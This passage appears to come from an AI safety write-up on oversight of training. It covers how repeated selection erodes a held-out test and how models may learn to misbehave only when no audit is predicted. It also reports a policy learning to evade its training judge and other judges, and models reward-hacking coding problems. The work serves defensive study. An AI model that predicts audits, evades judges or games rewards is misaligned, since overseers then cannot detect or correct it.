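A held-out test loses some of its value each time an overseer uses it to decide what to keep. Suppose a test catches a badly trained model 80% of the time. If the overseer discards each model that fails and trains another, and the same problem recurs in all ten attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one bad model passes. Repeated selection has an effect similar to training against the test, even though no gradient from the test reaches the model.

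*3 levels of threat obfuscation* warns that if developers find misbehaviour in an audit and train the model not to repeat it, the model may instead learn to predict audits and misbehave only when it predicts none. The essay suggests that developers should sometimes start again with a better method. For a screen, this would mean restoring a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, fixing the loophole, and retraining without using the audit that found the behaviour.

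An additional monitor may be less independent than it appears. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the judge used in training became 43% less accurate as the policy learned to evade it. Three other judges not used in training became 30% to 34% less accurate on the same responses. An overseer should therefore choose checks that rely on different information, such as gradients, hidden tests and human inspection, and confirm that they don't all miss the same hacks.

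The screen has less hacking to catch when models have less incentive to hack. When Wong and colleagues trained models without a monitor, the models learned to hack in all runs on hard coding problems and in 60% of runs on easier ones, where honest attempts earned reward more often. In their biography environment, the original judge had not helped at all, but combining easier problems with a lower flagging threshold and a more capable judge eliminated most of the hacking.
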